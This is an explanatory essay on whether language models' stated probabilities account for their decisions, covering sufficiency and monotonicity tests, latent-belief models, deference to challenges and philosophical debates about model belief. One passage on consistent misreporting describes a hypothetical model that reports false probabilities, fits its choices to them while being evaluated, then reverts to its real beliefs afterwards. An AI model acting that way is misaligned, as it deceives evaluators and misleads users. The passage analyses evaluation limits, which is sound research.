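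Binning does less harm here than in the sufficiency test, because if the average tilt never falls as the reported probability rises, its mean can't fall from one bin to the next either. Ordinary noise in the reports usually does little harm as well. It flattens the relationship for the invented model that misstated its belief one time in ten, but doesn't reverse it. The share of "yes" diagnoses still rises from 10% at a report of 20% to 90% at a report of 80%.

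### What the margin misses

Suppose a model has only two actions and answers "yes" 20% of the time in the low bin, 70% in the middle bin and 20% in the high bin. If "yes" has the higher tilt, the average tilt falls by 0.5 from the middle bin to the high bin. If "no" has the higher tilt, it falls by 0.5 from the low bin to the middle bin. The margin is −0.5 in both cases, so the model clearly fails.

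Suppose the tester now also allows the model to defer, and the model never does. Its behaviour is unchanged, but the tester can set the tilts of "yes" and "no" to 0 and the tilt of deferral to 1. The average tilt is then the share of deferrals, which is zero in every bin, so the margin rises to 0 and the violation disappears. The definition of the agent requires only that the tilts not all be equal, and giving a different tilt to an option the model never takes meets that requirement without restricting the model's behaviour.

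The same trick also works, though slightly less well, when the model rarely defers. If deferrals make up at most 5% of the answers in each bin, these tilts guarantee a margin of at least −0.05, however erratically the model chooses between "yes" and "no".

The perverse model, which tests only the patients with the lowest reported risk, also satisfies monotonicity unless the tester requires that a test be worth more for an ill patient than for a healthy one. If the tilts are unconstrained, the program can give "no test" the higher tilt, and the model then appears to have a consistent preference for testing healthy people.

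We can remove both problems by fixing the tilt of "no" at 0 and the tilt of "yes" at 1, leaving only the tilt of deferral free. The margin in the example then returns to −0.5, and the perverse model fails the test. This requires an assumption about the model's preferences, but few people would object to assuming that diagnosing a disease is worth more when the patient has it.

A margin of exactly zero is also hard to interpret. The average tilt lies between 0 and 1, so with five bins the four steps can't all exceed 0.25. A strict maximizer of expected utility that switches from "no" to "yes" at 50% would have "yes" shares of about 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 in five equal bins. Its margin is zero because its average tilt doesn't change between the first two bins, while a hesitant agent whose "yes" share rises by only five points per bin gets 0.05. The margin shows whether choices ever move the wrong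 way, but it doesn't measure how well a model decides.

### Results from the diagnosis tasks

In the later version of their paper, Yamin and colleagues tested 16 pairs of model and task. The margin was clearly above zero in nine pairs and compatible with zero in six. The only violation was Llama-4 Scout on the fever task. On this evidence, models' diagnoses nearly always move with their reported probabilities in a way that some set of preferences could explain. The models did better on this test than on sufficiency.

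The test is also easier to pass. Each task had 200 patients, or 40 per bin if the bins are equal. A share near one half then has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so a small reversal could easily go unnoticed. And because every model could defer, the program could always shift weight onto deferral.

The February version of the study used a stricter test that fixed the direction of each comparison in advance. It required that, as the stated probability rose, "yes" not become less common relative to "no" or deferral, and deferral not become less common relative to "no". Yamin and colleagues compared every pair of bins and calculated the share of comparisons with a statistically significant fall. Eight of the 16 combinations of model and task had no significant falls, including all four for GPT-5 at high effort. The table shows the other eight.

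| Task and model | Yes against no | Yes against defer | Defer against no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| Crying, GPT-5, minimal effort | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Crying, Llama-4 Scout | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Fever, GPT-5, minimal effort | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Fever, DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Fever, Llama-4 Scout | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Diabetes, DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Diabetes, Llama-4 Scout | 50% | 33% | 0% |

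Five bins give ten comparisons, so an entry of 10% means one comparison failed. That is weak evidence, because each comparison has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm. The entries of 20% and 30% are stronger evidence, and all of them involve deferral.

Some of these failures may come from the test itself, because the pairwise rule holds for agents that follow the logit rule but not for every perturbed utility maximizer. For example, if an agent's penalty is half the sum of its squared choice probabilities, each choice probability is the option's expected utility minus a common amount that makes the probabilities add up to one, provided none becomes negative. Suppose its expected utilities for "no", deferral and "yes" are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 at a belief of 20%, and 0.5, 0.26 and 0.9 at a belief of 80%. Its choice probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 at the lower belief and 0.28, 0.04 and 0.68 at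 the higher one. Deferral gains value relative to "no", yet its share of the answers other than "yes" drops from 29% to 12.5%. This agent would fail the February test even though it maximizes perturbed utility, and it would correctly pass the later test.

That explanation doesn't cover Llama-4 Scout on diabetes, the only pair that failed any comparisons between "yes" and "no". It failed half of them, yet the later test didn't flag it. The later test allows "no" to have the higher utility in illness, or all the weight to go to deferral, and either could let this pair pass. The published figures don't show which happened. For this pair, the February result is therefore better evidence of whether the model diagnoses diabetes more often when it reports a higher risk.

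The fever result for Llama-4 Scout is easier to reconcile with the February comparisons. If all three comparisons had moved in the right direction everywhere, tilts of 0, 0.5 and 1 would have given a margin of at least zero. A real violation of the later condition therefore implies at least one pairwise reversal, and one appeared in the February comparisons.

Smolin and Wilder studied decisions with two options, where monotonicity means only that the probability of acting rises with the belief. They plotted how often models acted as a function of a latent belief, a number inferred from many of a model's answers on one case rather than from a single report. Less capable models acted more often as this number rose, but the relationship was weak and noisy. More capable models came closer to switching sharply at a threshold.

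Their statistical model assumes the direction, because it describes each decision with an S-shaped curve whose slope must be positive. They also tried a more flexible curve, made of straight segments between seven fixed points, for all nine language models in all three domains, but it predicted the models' answers no better. Because the flexible curve also had to rise, this comparison supports the S-shaped curve but gives little evidence about whether an unrestricted curve would ever turn down.

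### Whether models defend the answers they are sure of

A person who is sure of an answer should be harder to talk out of it. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested whether this holds for language models. They asked a model a question, recorded its answer, and then challenged it with a statement such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect". The model could then keep or change its answer. In the terms used here, the uncertain event is that the first answer was right, and keeping the answer is the better action if it was.

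They sorted answers into ten bins by the model's confidence, computed how often the model kept its answer in each bin, and took the rank correlation between confidence and that rate. A score of 1, which they call perfect deference-consistency, means the model kept its answer more often with every step up in confidence. A score of −1 means the reverse. The four datasets covered predicting the output of computer code, short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and school mathematics (GSM-Symbolic).

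| Model | Code | SimpleQA | GPQA | GSM-Symbolic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.75 | −0.17 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate of the four models on every dataset but had the lowest average score, so a model's accuracy doesn't reliably indicate whether its confidence governs how it responds to a challenge. Its score of −0.17 on GPQA is best read as no relationship, because with only ten bins, a rank correlation needs to be about 0.65 in size before chance is an unlikely explanation.

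Pal and colleagues inferred the confidence in this table rather than asking the model to state a probability. They asked the model whether its answer was true or false, and compared the probabilities it assigned to "T" and "F" as the next token. For three smaller open models, they also measured the share of 100 repeated answers that agreed with the original one. The two measures can give opposite results for the same behaviour. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 with token probabilities and 0.64 with repeated answers. A model may therefore appear to ignore its confidence only because the tester picked the wrong measure of it.

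A challenge is also new evidence, so the model's confidence can change after it. The test still works if the model treats every objection as equally informative, because Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of being right by the same factor for every answer, and the order stays the same. But users who object to an answer about a famous date may be right more often than users who object to an answer about quantum chemistry. A model that gives more weight to objections about the date could give up some confident answers before less confident ones without being inconsistent.

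The challenge may also lead the model to check its work and find a mistake. On average, all seven models kept correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 8 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 34 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If correct answers tend to have higher confidence, this checking could produce a positive score even if confidence played no part in the decision. Pal and colleagues therefore computed separate scores for answers that were initially right and those that were initially wrong. GPT-4o averaged 0.77 for right answers and 0.75 for wrong ones, so checking doesn't explain its result. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.55 for right answers and −0.06 for wrong ones.

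When the open models had to end each answer with a percentage for their confidence, their average scores based on repeated answers rose from 0.59 to 0.77 for Llama, from 0.58 to 0.83 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.69 to 0.82 for Mistral Small. The percentage is still in the conversation when the model is challenged, so the model can use it to decide whether to give way. Separate conversations are meant to prevent this influence, but here it is useful. The scores based on token probabilities improved only for Mistral.

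Pal and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity directly. They computed the average difference in activity between cases where a model kept its answer and cases where it changed its answer, then added a multiple of that difference while the model responded. Mistral's score on GPQA rose from −0.47 to 0.46, and Llama's from 0.22 to 0.56. These scores include the examples they used to choose where to add the difference and which multiple to use, so the gains on new questions may be smaller.

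### What passing both tests establishes

A near-rational agent that believes its reports must satisfy both sufficiency and monotonicity. Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions together are also enough. If the choices carry no information about the outcome beyond what is in the report, and some utility function with unequal tilts makes the choices cyclically monotone, then some such agent, believing the reported probability, would produce exactly the same joint distribution of reports, choices and outcomes.

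The main step is to assign each list of choice probabilities a penalty that makes the observed choices optimal, so that an agent with one belief never prefers the list belonging to another belief. Such penalties exist exactly when no cycle of swaps between lists would bring a total gain, and cyclic monotonicity guarantees that no cycle does.

To illustrate, suppose the reports in the three-bin example are 10%, 50% and 90%. Every action is worth 0 if the patient is healthy. If the patient is ill, "no" is worth 0, deferral 0.5 and "yes" 1. The penalty is 0 for the low bin's choice probabilities, 0.105 for the middle bin's and 0.35 for the high bin's. The table shows expected utility minus penalty.

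| Belief | Low bin's choices | Middle bin's choices | High bin's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.01** | −0.06 | −0.27 |
| 50% | 0.05 | **0.12** | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.30 | **0.37** |

At every belief, the best list is the one the model used. To complete the agent, we give each mixture of the three lists the same mixture of their penalties and rule out all other lists. The model's choices depend on the outcome only through the report (sufficiency), so an agent that draws its action at random from the best list for its belief reproduces the whole table of data.

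The theorem relaxes the original definition slightly by requiring only that the penalty be convex, not strictly convex. The agent may therefore be indifferent between several lists and have to choose one.

Without the penalty, the agent in this example would say "yes" to everyone, since "yes" is never worse than the alternatives. Only the penalty makes it reluctant when its belief is low. Because a penalty can account for such reluctance, a model that recommended a cheap and harmless test only above 90% would pass just as easily as one that recommended it above 10%. Passing both tests therefore doesn't show that a model's decision threshold is sensible.

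By the theorem, no analysis of the reports, choices and outcomes from one task alone can distinguish a model that truly satisfies both conditions from an agent that believes what it reports. This result is about the true frequencies, which a tester with 200 patients can only estimate.

### Consistent misreporting passes

The model behaves like the agent in the theorem but may not be that agent. A model that halves every probability before reporting it would pass both tests, as would any other model whose reports always rise with its beliefs.

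If the tilts are free, even a model that reports the opposite of what it believes can pass these tests. For example, it might say 90% when it believes 10%, then advise against a medical test. The results can't distinguish this model from one that believes the 90% and prefers to test healthy people. Fixing the tilts of "yes" and "no" would catch this model, but not one that reports probabilities slightly lower than it believes.

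Selective misreporting is easier to detect. Suppose a model tests patients when it believes their risk is at least 20%, but reports half the risk it believes only for patients at one hospital. Among patients with a reported risk of 15%, it then tests those it believes have a 30% risk but not those it believes have a 15% risk. If its beliefs are accurate, the disease is twice as common among the tested patients, and the sufficiency test detects this difference.

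A strategic model could avoid that by making its choices fit its false reports, withholding the test from everyone whose probability it reports as 15%. It would make some worse decisions while being evaluated, but could go back to using its real beliefs afterwards. These evaluations can show that a model's reports fail to account for its choices in the cases examined, but a pass doesn't rule out false reports from a model that can identify those cases.

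## Inferring one belief from many answers

The sufficiency and monotonicity tests both treat the stated probability as the candidate belief, so noise in a single answer can make an honest model fail. Smolin and Wilder instead ask a model sixteen questions about the same case and treat every answer, including the stated probability, as an imperfect measure of one unobserved number, the latent belief. If the model acts as though it has a belief about the case, an observer who infers this latent belief from some of the answers should be able to predict the rest.

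### One number behind sixteen answers

A single number can encode any set of answers if nothing restricts the encoding. Thirteen of the sixteen questions ask for a choice between two actions, so an observer could record any of the 8,192 possible combinations as the binary digits of one number that has nothing to do with belief. In their statistical model, Smolin and Wilder therefore limit how the latent belief, z, can affect the answers.

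1. Before seeing any answers about a case, the observer has a prior distribution for z, which lies between 0 and 1. The data determine its shape. The logarithm of its density follows straight lines between seven control points, and the fitting procedure sets the heights of the points.
2. The stated probability follows a Beta distribution, a standard bell-like or skewed curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters zφ and (1 − z)φ. Its average is z and its standard deviation is √(z(1 − z)/(φ + 1)), so a larger φ means steadier reports.
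3. Each choice between two actions follows a logistic curve:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes}\mid z)}{1-\Pr(\text{yes}\mid z)} = \alpha + \beta\,\log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta>0.$$

Every question has its own α and β. The slope β must be positive, so a higher belief always makes "yes" more likely.

4. Two questions ask the model to pick one of five ordered options, for example from "very unlikely" to "very likely". They follow an ordered version of the same curve, in which a higher z shifts the answer towards the higher options.
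5. Once z is known, the answers are independent, so one answer gives no further help in predicting another.

The last assumption resembles decision-sufficiency, but it concerns what the answers reveal about each other rather than about the true outcome. The positive slopes impose monotonicity. A model that badly violated either condition would be hard to predict this way.

These limits make it hard for z to encode an arbitrary pattern of choices. If each curve jumped straight from "no" to "yes", the thirteen choices would change one at a time as z rose from 0 to 1, so at most 14 of the 8,192 possible combinations could occur. Real curves are more gradual, so the other combinations can occur, but the statistical model assigns most of them a low probability.

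Setting the average report equal to z puts the latent belief on the scale of the model's own reports, but doesn't make that scale correct. If a model halved every probability before stating it, the inferred latent beliefs would be halved too.

### A patient worked by hand

Suppose a model's belief that a kidney patient has the disease can only be 10%, 20% or 40%, and that these values have prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The observer has two answers from the model. It gave 20% when asked for a probability, and it declined a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise.

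If φ = 20, reports from a belief of 20% have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The Beta density at a report of 20% is 1.54 for a belief of 10%, 4.36 for 20% and 0.66 for 40%. For the bet, we assume a slope of 2 and a threshold of 20%, the belief at which the model accepts half the time. The odds of accepting are the belief's odds divided by the threshold's odds, all squared. At a belief of 10%, they are (0.111/0.25)², or about 0.2, so the model accepts 16% of the time and declines 84%.

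Multiplying along each row and rescaling the products to add up to one gives the updated belief.

| Belief | Prior | Density of a 20% report | Chance of declining the bet | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.54 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 49% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 4.36 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 50% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1% |

The average latent belief is now about 15%, below the model's stated probability of 20%. If the model had accepted the bet, the average would have been 21%.

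The observer can now predict an answer that wasn't used to infer the belief. Suppose the question is whether to test the patient when a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and the fitted curve shows the model recommending the test half the time at a belief of 10%. With the same slope as before, the model recommends the test 50%, 84% or 97% of the time at the three beliefs. Weighting these by the updated probabilities gives a prediction of 67%. If the model had accepted the bet, the prediction would have been 81%.

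Smolin and Wilder do the same with a continuous range of beliefs. They choose the prior, φ and all the curves to make the answers in a set of training cases as probable as possible, averaging over the unknown belief in each case. They then fix those values and predict answers for cases not used in the fitting.

### Nine models and 216,000 answers

The study covers nine language models: Gemma 3 in three sizes (4B, 12B and 27B, where B means billion parameters), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model answered sixteen questions about each case, with 500 cases in each of three domains, for 216,000 answers in all.

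| Domain | Uncertain event | Choice with no stated stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | The patient has chronic kidney disease | Recommend screening or not |
| Werewolf | A named player is a werewolf | Vote to eliminate the player or not |
| Social science experiments | The average outcome is higher in Condition A than in Condition B | Which condition to carry forward into a new experiment |

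Three questions ask how likely the event is. One asks for the probability as a number, one for a rating, and one for the range that contains the probability. The other thirteen ask for a choice. One of these is the choice in the table, and the other twelve specify when to act. Four of the twelve state a probability threshold, four offer a bet, and four state how bad one kind of mistake is relative to the other.

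Smolin and Wilder fitted the statistical model separately for each language model and domain. They used about 64% of the cases for fitting, 16% to decide when to stop fitting and 20%, or about 100 cases, for testing. In one test they predicted the thirteen choices from the three answers about probability, and in the other they did the reverse.

They scored the predictions in two ways. The first, the concordance index, measures how often the predictions correctly order two cases that the model answered differently. Guessing scores 0.5. The second, R², is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for.

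In all three domains, highly capable models had concordance between 0.8 and 0.95 and R² between 60% and 90%. Less capable models scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with the models' positions on a general capability index.

The averages weight all thirteen choices equally, and twelve of them state a threshold, odds or costs. A model can answer those twelve by writing down an estimate and applying the stated rule. Its estimates still have to agree across separate conversations, but only the remaining one shows how the model decides when probabilities and payoffs aren't mentioned.

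### What a single stated probability recovers

If an observer needs fifteen answers to infer a belief, a user who asks one question learns little. Smolin and Wilder measured how much of the latent belief's predictive success comes from the stated number alone. They predicted each of the other fifteen answers twice, first from the number and then from all the remaining answers, and compared how far each prediction rose above guessing:

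$$\frac{\text{concordance from the number alone} - 0.5}{\text{concordance from all other answers} - 0.5}.$$

If the two concordances were 0.87 and 0.90, for example, the ratio would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. For the best models, the actual ratio was above 90%.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a stated probability can account for a model's choices. Fourteen more answers, most of them choices, added less than a tenth to what the stated probability had already supplied. The result also fits the small prediction gains that Yamin and colleagues found for GPT-5 at high effort, although the tasks and models were different.

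For weak models, the latent belief predicted choices less well, and the number was a considerably worse summary of that belief. When Smolin and Wilder repeated the comparison with R², the number again retained most of the latent belief's predictive performance for the strongest models. It retained less for several weaker ones, especially in forecasting experiments.

The observer in this comparison has an advantage over an ordinary user. Both predictions rely on curves fitted to hundreds of the model's earlier answers, so the observer knows roughly how high the model's belief has to be before it recommends a test. A doctor who hears "15%" from an unfamiliar model doesn't know that threshold.

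### Predictions for new instructions and new domains

A harder test removes part of that advantage. Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate curves for the twelve choices with stated stakes by a single formula. If τ is the decision threshold that the instructions imply, then

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes}\mid z)}{1-\Pr(\text{yes}\mid z)} = \alpha + \beta\left[\log\frac{z}{1-z} - \log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\right].$$

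Now α and β are the same for every question, so we can use the formula to make a prediction about any new instruction whose threshold we can work out.

They fitted it to two of the three kinds of instruction, such as bets and costs, and predicted the answers to the third. They also fitted it to two domains, Werewolf games and social science experiments, and predicted the answers in a third, kidney patients. In the hardest version, both the kind of instruction and the domain were new.

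For the most capable models, all these predictions remained accurate. The chance that they ranked a case in which the model acted above one in which it didn't was close to 1, and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. These figures use beliefs inferred from other choices. When Smolin and Wilder inferred them from the three answers about probability instead, the results were similar, except that R² was lower when Werewolf was the new domain.

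For less capable models, prediction got much worse when the instructions or domain changed. An observer could still learn how such a model's latent belief relates to one kind of choice, but had to relearn the relationship for the next kind. This is partly because the level of belief at which these models acted changed when equivalent stakes were worded differently.

### Does the latent belief leave out information about the outcome?

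An inferred belief could predict a model's answers and still omit something the model uses. Smolin and Wilder therefore ran the sufficiency test with the latent belief in place of the model's stated probability. The average violation was below 5% for highly capable models.

That percentage is easier to interpret as a change in a forecast. In the kidney domain, where 18.2% of the test cases had the disease, a 5% violation means that learning the model's choice would change a well-informed observer's forecast by an average of 1.8 percentage points. In Werewolf, where 48.2% of the players in question were werewolves, the same violation would mean an average change of 4.8 points. For the hundred patients at 50%, whose diagnoses separated the ill from the healthy, the change was 30 points.

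This test is less strict than the one for single reports, because Smolin and Wilder infer the latent belief from all sixteen answers, including the choice they are testing. The belief therefore already partly reflects any information that choice carries about the outcome. One choice among sixteen should usually have only a modest influence. Using many answers also removes much of the noise that can make an honest report fail. A stricter version would leave out the tested choice and correct for the remaining noise.

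Choices that hardly vary also lower the average. If a model declines a bet in only six of 100 cases, those refusals can add only a little to the score, regardless of the model's knowledge. Smolin and Wilder excluded a question if either answer appeared fewer than six times, which removed 15 of the 351 combinations of model, domain and choice. Sampling error raises the score, because the score adds up absolute differences and chance differences therefore don't cancel out.

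### Why a second number did not help

If a model's answers depended on two judgements, one number would be a poor summary. Smolin and Wilder tested this by adding a second latent number. The average stated probability still had to equal the first number, but a choice could become either more or less likely as the second one rose. They predicted each answer from the other fifteen, for all nine models in all three domains. The predictions were almost exactly as good as those made with one number.

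Suppose a model hesitated to recommend screening for frail patients, whatever their risk of kidney disease. Frailty would affect its answers to the nine screening questions but shouldn't affect its answers to the four bets, since accepting a bet does nothing to the patient. An observer with two latent numbers could detect the hesitation in eight of the screening answers and use it to predict the ninth. The result makes a strong influence of this kind unlikely.

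It does not exclude every other influence. If frailty affected only the plain recommendation, made without stated stakes, no other answer would reveal it, so the second number couldn't help. A trait that rose in step with the risk of disease would also go unnoticed. So would a model's general reluctance to bet, because it is the same in every case and the constant α absorbs it. With about 320 cases to fit each richer model, noise could hide a small real improvement.

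The more flexible curves, which also had to rise, didn't improve prediction either. They could have represented a model that becomes barely more likely to act as its belief rises from 15% to 50%, then much more likely as it rises from 50% to 85%. If such behaviour had been common, the simple logistic curve would have predicted noticeably worse than the flexible ones. The flexible curves were too coarse to detect irregularities within either range.

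### Belief, or how bad the case looks

A critic could accept all these predictions and still argue that the latent number measures a general impression of severity rather than a belief. A description of a 70-year-old with high blood pressure and diabetes looks worse than one of a healthy 30-year-old. If a model simply became more inclined to say "yes" to everything as a description looked worse, its sixteen answers would rise together, and one number would predict them. The second number's failure to help doesn't rule this out, because a single impression of severity would also need only one number.

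The predictions across domains are better evidence that the latent number is a probability and not just an impression of severity. An impression of severity has no natural units, so it can't determine whether a 4:1 bet is worth taking. With a probability, the bet is worth taking above 20%, whether the case is a kidney patient or a suspected werewolf. For the strongest models, a single formula that includes the stated threshold predicts choices in a domain it wasn't fitted to. That would be a strange coincidence if the latent number measured only how alarming the description was.

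The argument is weaker for the other models, whose choices didn't transfer well. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models can still have degrees of belief without holding them directly as probabilities. The same results would fit a model that has an impression of severity and translates it into a number only when asked.

Severity can also mean how much harm the disease would do if the patient had it. Under the convention that Yamin and colleagues adopt, a preference for testing the patients who would suffer most can count as part of the belief. A tester who writes the cases can separate that preference from the belief, for example by adding that the patient is about to start a drug that is dangerous for people with kidney disease. This makes an undetected case more harmful but no more likely, so the stated probability should stay the same while the plain recommendation shifts towards screening.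 If the stated probability also rose, the latent number would be tracking harm.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, discuss a related distinction from philosophy, between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. A defence lawyer may accept a client's innocence without believing in it. Philosophers distinguish the two by varying the evidence and the practical stakes separately, because belief should follow the evidence, whereas acceptance can change with the stakes.

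Smolin and Wilder vary the stakes for the same patient, making a missed case from 2 to 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If the stakes changed the state behind the strongest models' answers, the single formula should have predicted their choices less well than it did, so the result counts somewhat against the acceptance reading. But all the stakes are hypothetical points or costs in a prompt, and the experiment doesn't vary the evidence about a patient while holding everything else fixed.

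The observer could also test whether the latent number is specific to one language model by inferring it from that model's answers and using it to predict another model's choices. If GPT-5.6 Luna's answers predicted GPT-5.6 Terra's choices as well as Terra's own answers did, the number would mostly describe how the case looks to any competent reader. We would then learn little about either model in particular from the high concordance. Such a result wouldn't prove that neither model has beliefs, since two good doctors may agree about every patient. Smolin and Wilder do not report this comparison.

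### Cases with unusable answers

Dropping every case with an unreadable answer removed many cases for two of the nine models. It left only 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B and 81.4% for Gemma 3 4B. For the other seven models, at least 95.4% of cases remained in every domain.

Because a game counts only if all sixteen of its answers are readable, a small failure rate can exclude many games. If just under 3% of answers were unreadable and the failures were scattered at random, 37% of games would lose at least one answer. Llama's remaining games would then be a fair sample. If the failures were concentrated in the harder games, its published score would be too high.

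The results for capable models would change little even if the missing cases were unpredictable. Among the models that kept nearly all their cases, GLM-5 lost the most, but it still retained 95.4% of its Werewolf cases, so about 91% of all possible pairs contain two retained cases. If its concordance on those pairs were 0.90 and predictions for the other pairs were no better than guessing, its overall concordance would still be 0.86. For Llama's Werewolf cases, only 40% of pairs are intact, so the same assumption would lower a concordance of 0.75 to 0.60. Any bias from the missing cases therefore probably makes weak models look better than they are, and the real gap between weak and strong models may be wider than the published one.

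The losses were also avoidable. Inferring the latent belief requires multiplying the probabilities of the available answers, so a missing answer can be left out of the product. A reanalysis could keep a case with fifteen readable answers and check whether Llama's score changes.

### What successful prediction licenses

Smolin and Wilder claim that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs in these tasks. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. Whether the sceptic would be right depends on which account of belief is correct, and the accounts require different evidence.

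For an interpretationist, these results are close to what having a belief consists in. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) points out that another explanation, such as next-word prediction, does not count against attributing beliefs, because both explanations can be useful. It adds that even someone only partly convinced of interpretationism should become more confident that language models have beliefs when the models meet its conditions.

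The thermometer example raised the worry that the conditions are too easy to meet. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the philosopher William Child's distinction between pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable as a believer is enough to be one, and a supplemented version, which adds background conditions that could exclude thermometers. Wilder also holds that predictability alone is not enough, and that the prediction must go through something that behaves as a belief should. The restrictions on the curves and the predictions for new domains are attempts to meet that requirement, and they show much more than a good fit to familiar questions would. But no account gives a threshold of concordance above which a system counts as a believer, and the tasks involve only a single decision about one yes-or-no question.

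*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a broadly interpretationist view, but warns that a change of context easily changes what a language model appears to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Smolin and Wilder's sixteen prompts vary the question, but none of them assigns a character or applies pressure to agree with anyone. Their results show that beliefs are stable across questions, but those beliefs could still change when the prompt introduces a different character.

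### The sceptic's reply

Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that a question-answering program that only produces likely continuations of text has no beliefs, properly speaking, because it cannot use "true" and "false" in all the ways people do. In the paper's example, such a program and a person called Bob both say that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Someone can casually remark that both knew it, but only Bob can consult a map, ask somebody or argue about the answer.

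Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system does with how it does it. Training rewards a model for predicting text, but tracking what is true may be a good way to do that. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and they still came to track the truth.

That reply counters the claim that a next-word predictor, by its nature, can't have beliefs. Shanahan later disowned that claim. In a 2024 note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, he explained that he was concerned with when the word "belief" is appropriate. He thinks it applies most naturally to creatures that find things out and act differently as a result. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, but a simple chatbot can't. He thinks the word becomes more appropriate as systems gain images, web access, the ability to run code, and bodies.

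On this view, Smolin and Wilder's results support talking about beliefs as a convenient way to predict answers, which Shanahan never opposed. They don't cover the cases he cares about, because the models read a fixed description and answered, and couldn't order a blood test, read the result and change their recommendation. An experiment would bear directly on his criterion if it allowed this and checked whether the latent belief changed by the right amount after each result.

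Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, raise a different doubt, that good results on a test designed for people may not show humanlike understanding. In their example, BERT, an early language model, scored nearly as well as people on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers then found that words such as "not" gave away the right answers. When the researchers changed the questions to remove these clues, BERT did no better than chance. Mitchell and Krakauer warn that much larger models could exploit statistical patterns too complex for any tester to notice.

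A model that consistently used a shortcut would produce the kind of single number that Smolin and Wilder infer. If it judged kidney patients only by age, for example, it could still give sixteen coherent answers. It would understand little about kidneys, but it might still have a belief about the patient, just as a careless doctor who looks only at age still has an opinion. Shortcuts therefore cast more doubt on claims about understanding than on claims about belief.

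They do matter for how far the predictions extend. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses the name "robustness strategy" for arguments that a model's apparently humanlike behaviour fails to generalize as it should. For the strongest models, success with new domains and new kinds of instruction is evidence against such an argument. But those tests did not change the patients' descriptions. The equivalent of the BERT experiment would be to reword each description without changing the evidence and see whether the sixteen answers stay the same.

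### Looking for the number inside the network

Others hold that behaviour is only part of the evidence for belief. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein take belief to require both internal representations of the world and dispositions to act on them. Smolin and Wilder's results concern the dispositions. On this view, the latent belief would not count as a belief if no state inside the network corresponded to it, however well it predicted behaviour.

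There is some evidence that language models have internal states that could count as beliefs. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards to language models by training simple classifiers on their internal activity. In large models, this activity was a good guide to whether statements were true, and the models' behaviour changed reliably when the activity was pushed along the directions the classifiers had found. Training on varied data gave directions that worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate.

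Evidence from inside a model is also ambiguous. Friedman and Duede point out that a classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones might instead be picking out statements that experts widely believe, since the two sets mostly overlap. They also argue that such methods are too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance, which requires observing behaviour in many contexts. Herrmann and Levinstein argue the reverse, that language models offer too little behaviour, so researchers should look inside them.

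We can predict choices without settling much of this disagreement. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs" for states that an observer can interpret as beliefs based on a system's behaviour, whether or not they are real beliefs. The latent number fits that description for the strongest models. A quasi-belief is enough for a user who wants to know whether a stated 15% helps to explain a recommendation.

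A developer who wants to change the belief, or to detect when a model's stated probability differs from it, needs to know what in the network produces the belief. Researchers could look for internal activity that tracks Smolin and Wilder's estimate of the latent belief across cases, increase that activity, and check whether all sixteen answers change as the fitted curves predict. If only the stated probability changed, they would have found only what produces that report, not what drives the choices.

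## Checking choices against stated odds, penalties and thresholds

A model can pass the sufficiency and monotonicity tests even if it ignores how bad its mistakes would be. Suppose it recommends the kidney test whenever it reports a risk of at least 50%, whatever the user has said about missed cases. Its choices depend only on the risk it reports and change in the right direction as that risk rises, so it behaves like an agent with fixed preferences. But if the user has said that a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the model should recommend the test at any risk of 5% or more. It therefore gives the wrong advice whenever it reports a risk between 5% and 50%.

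A stricter method is to fix the payoffs in the prompt, work out which action they favour at the model's stated probability, and check whether the model takes that action. This method can also detect the model that halves every probability before reporting it, because that model starts recommending the test when its reported probability is only half the threshold implied by the payoffs.

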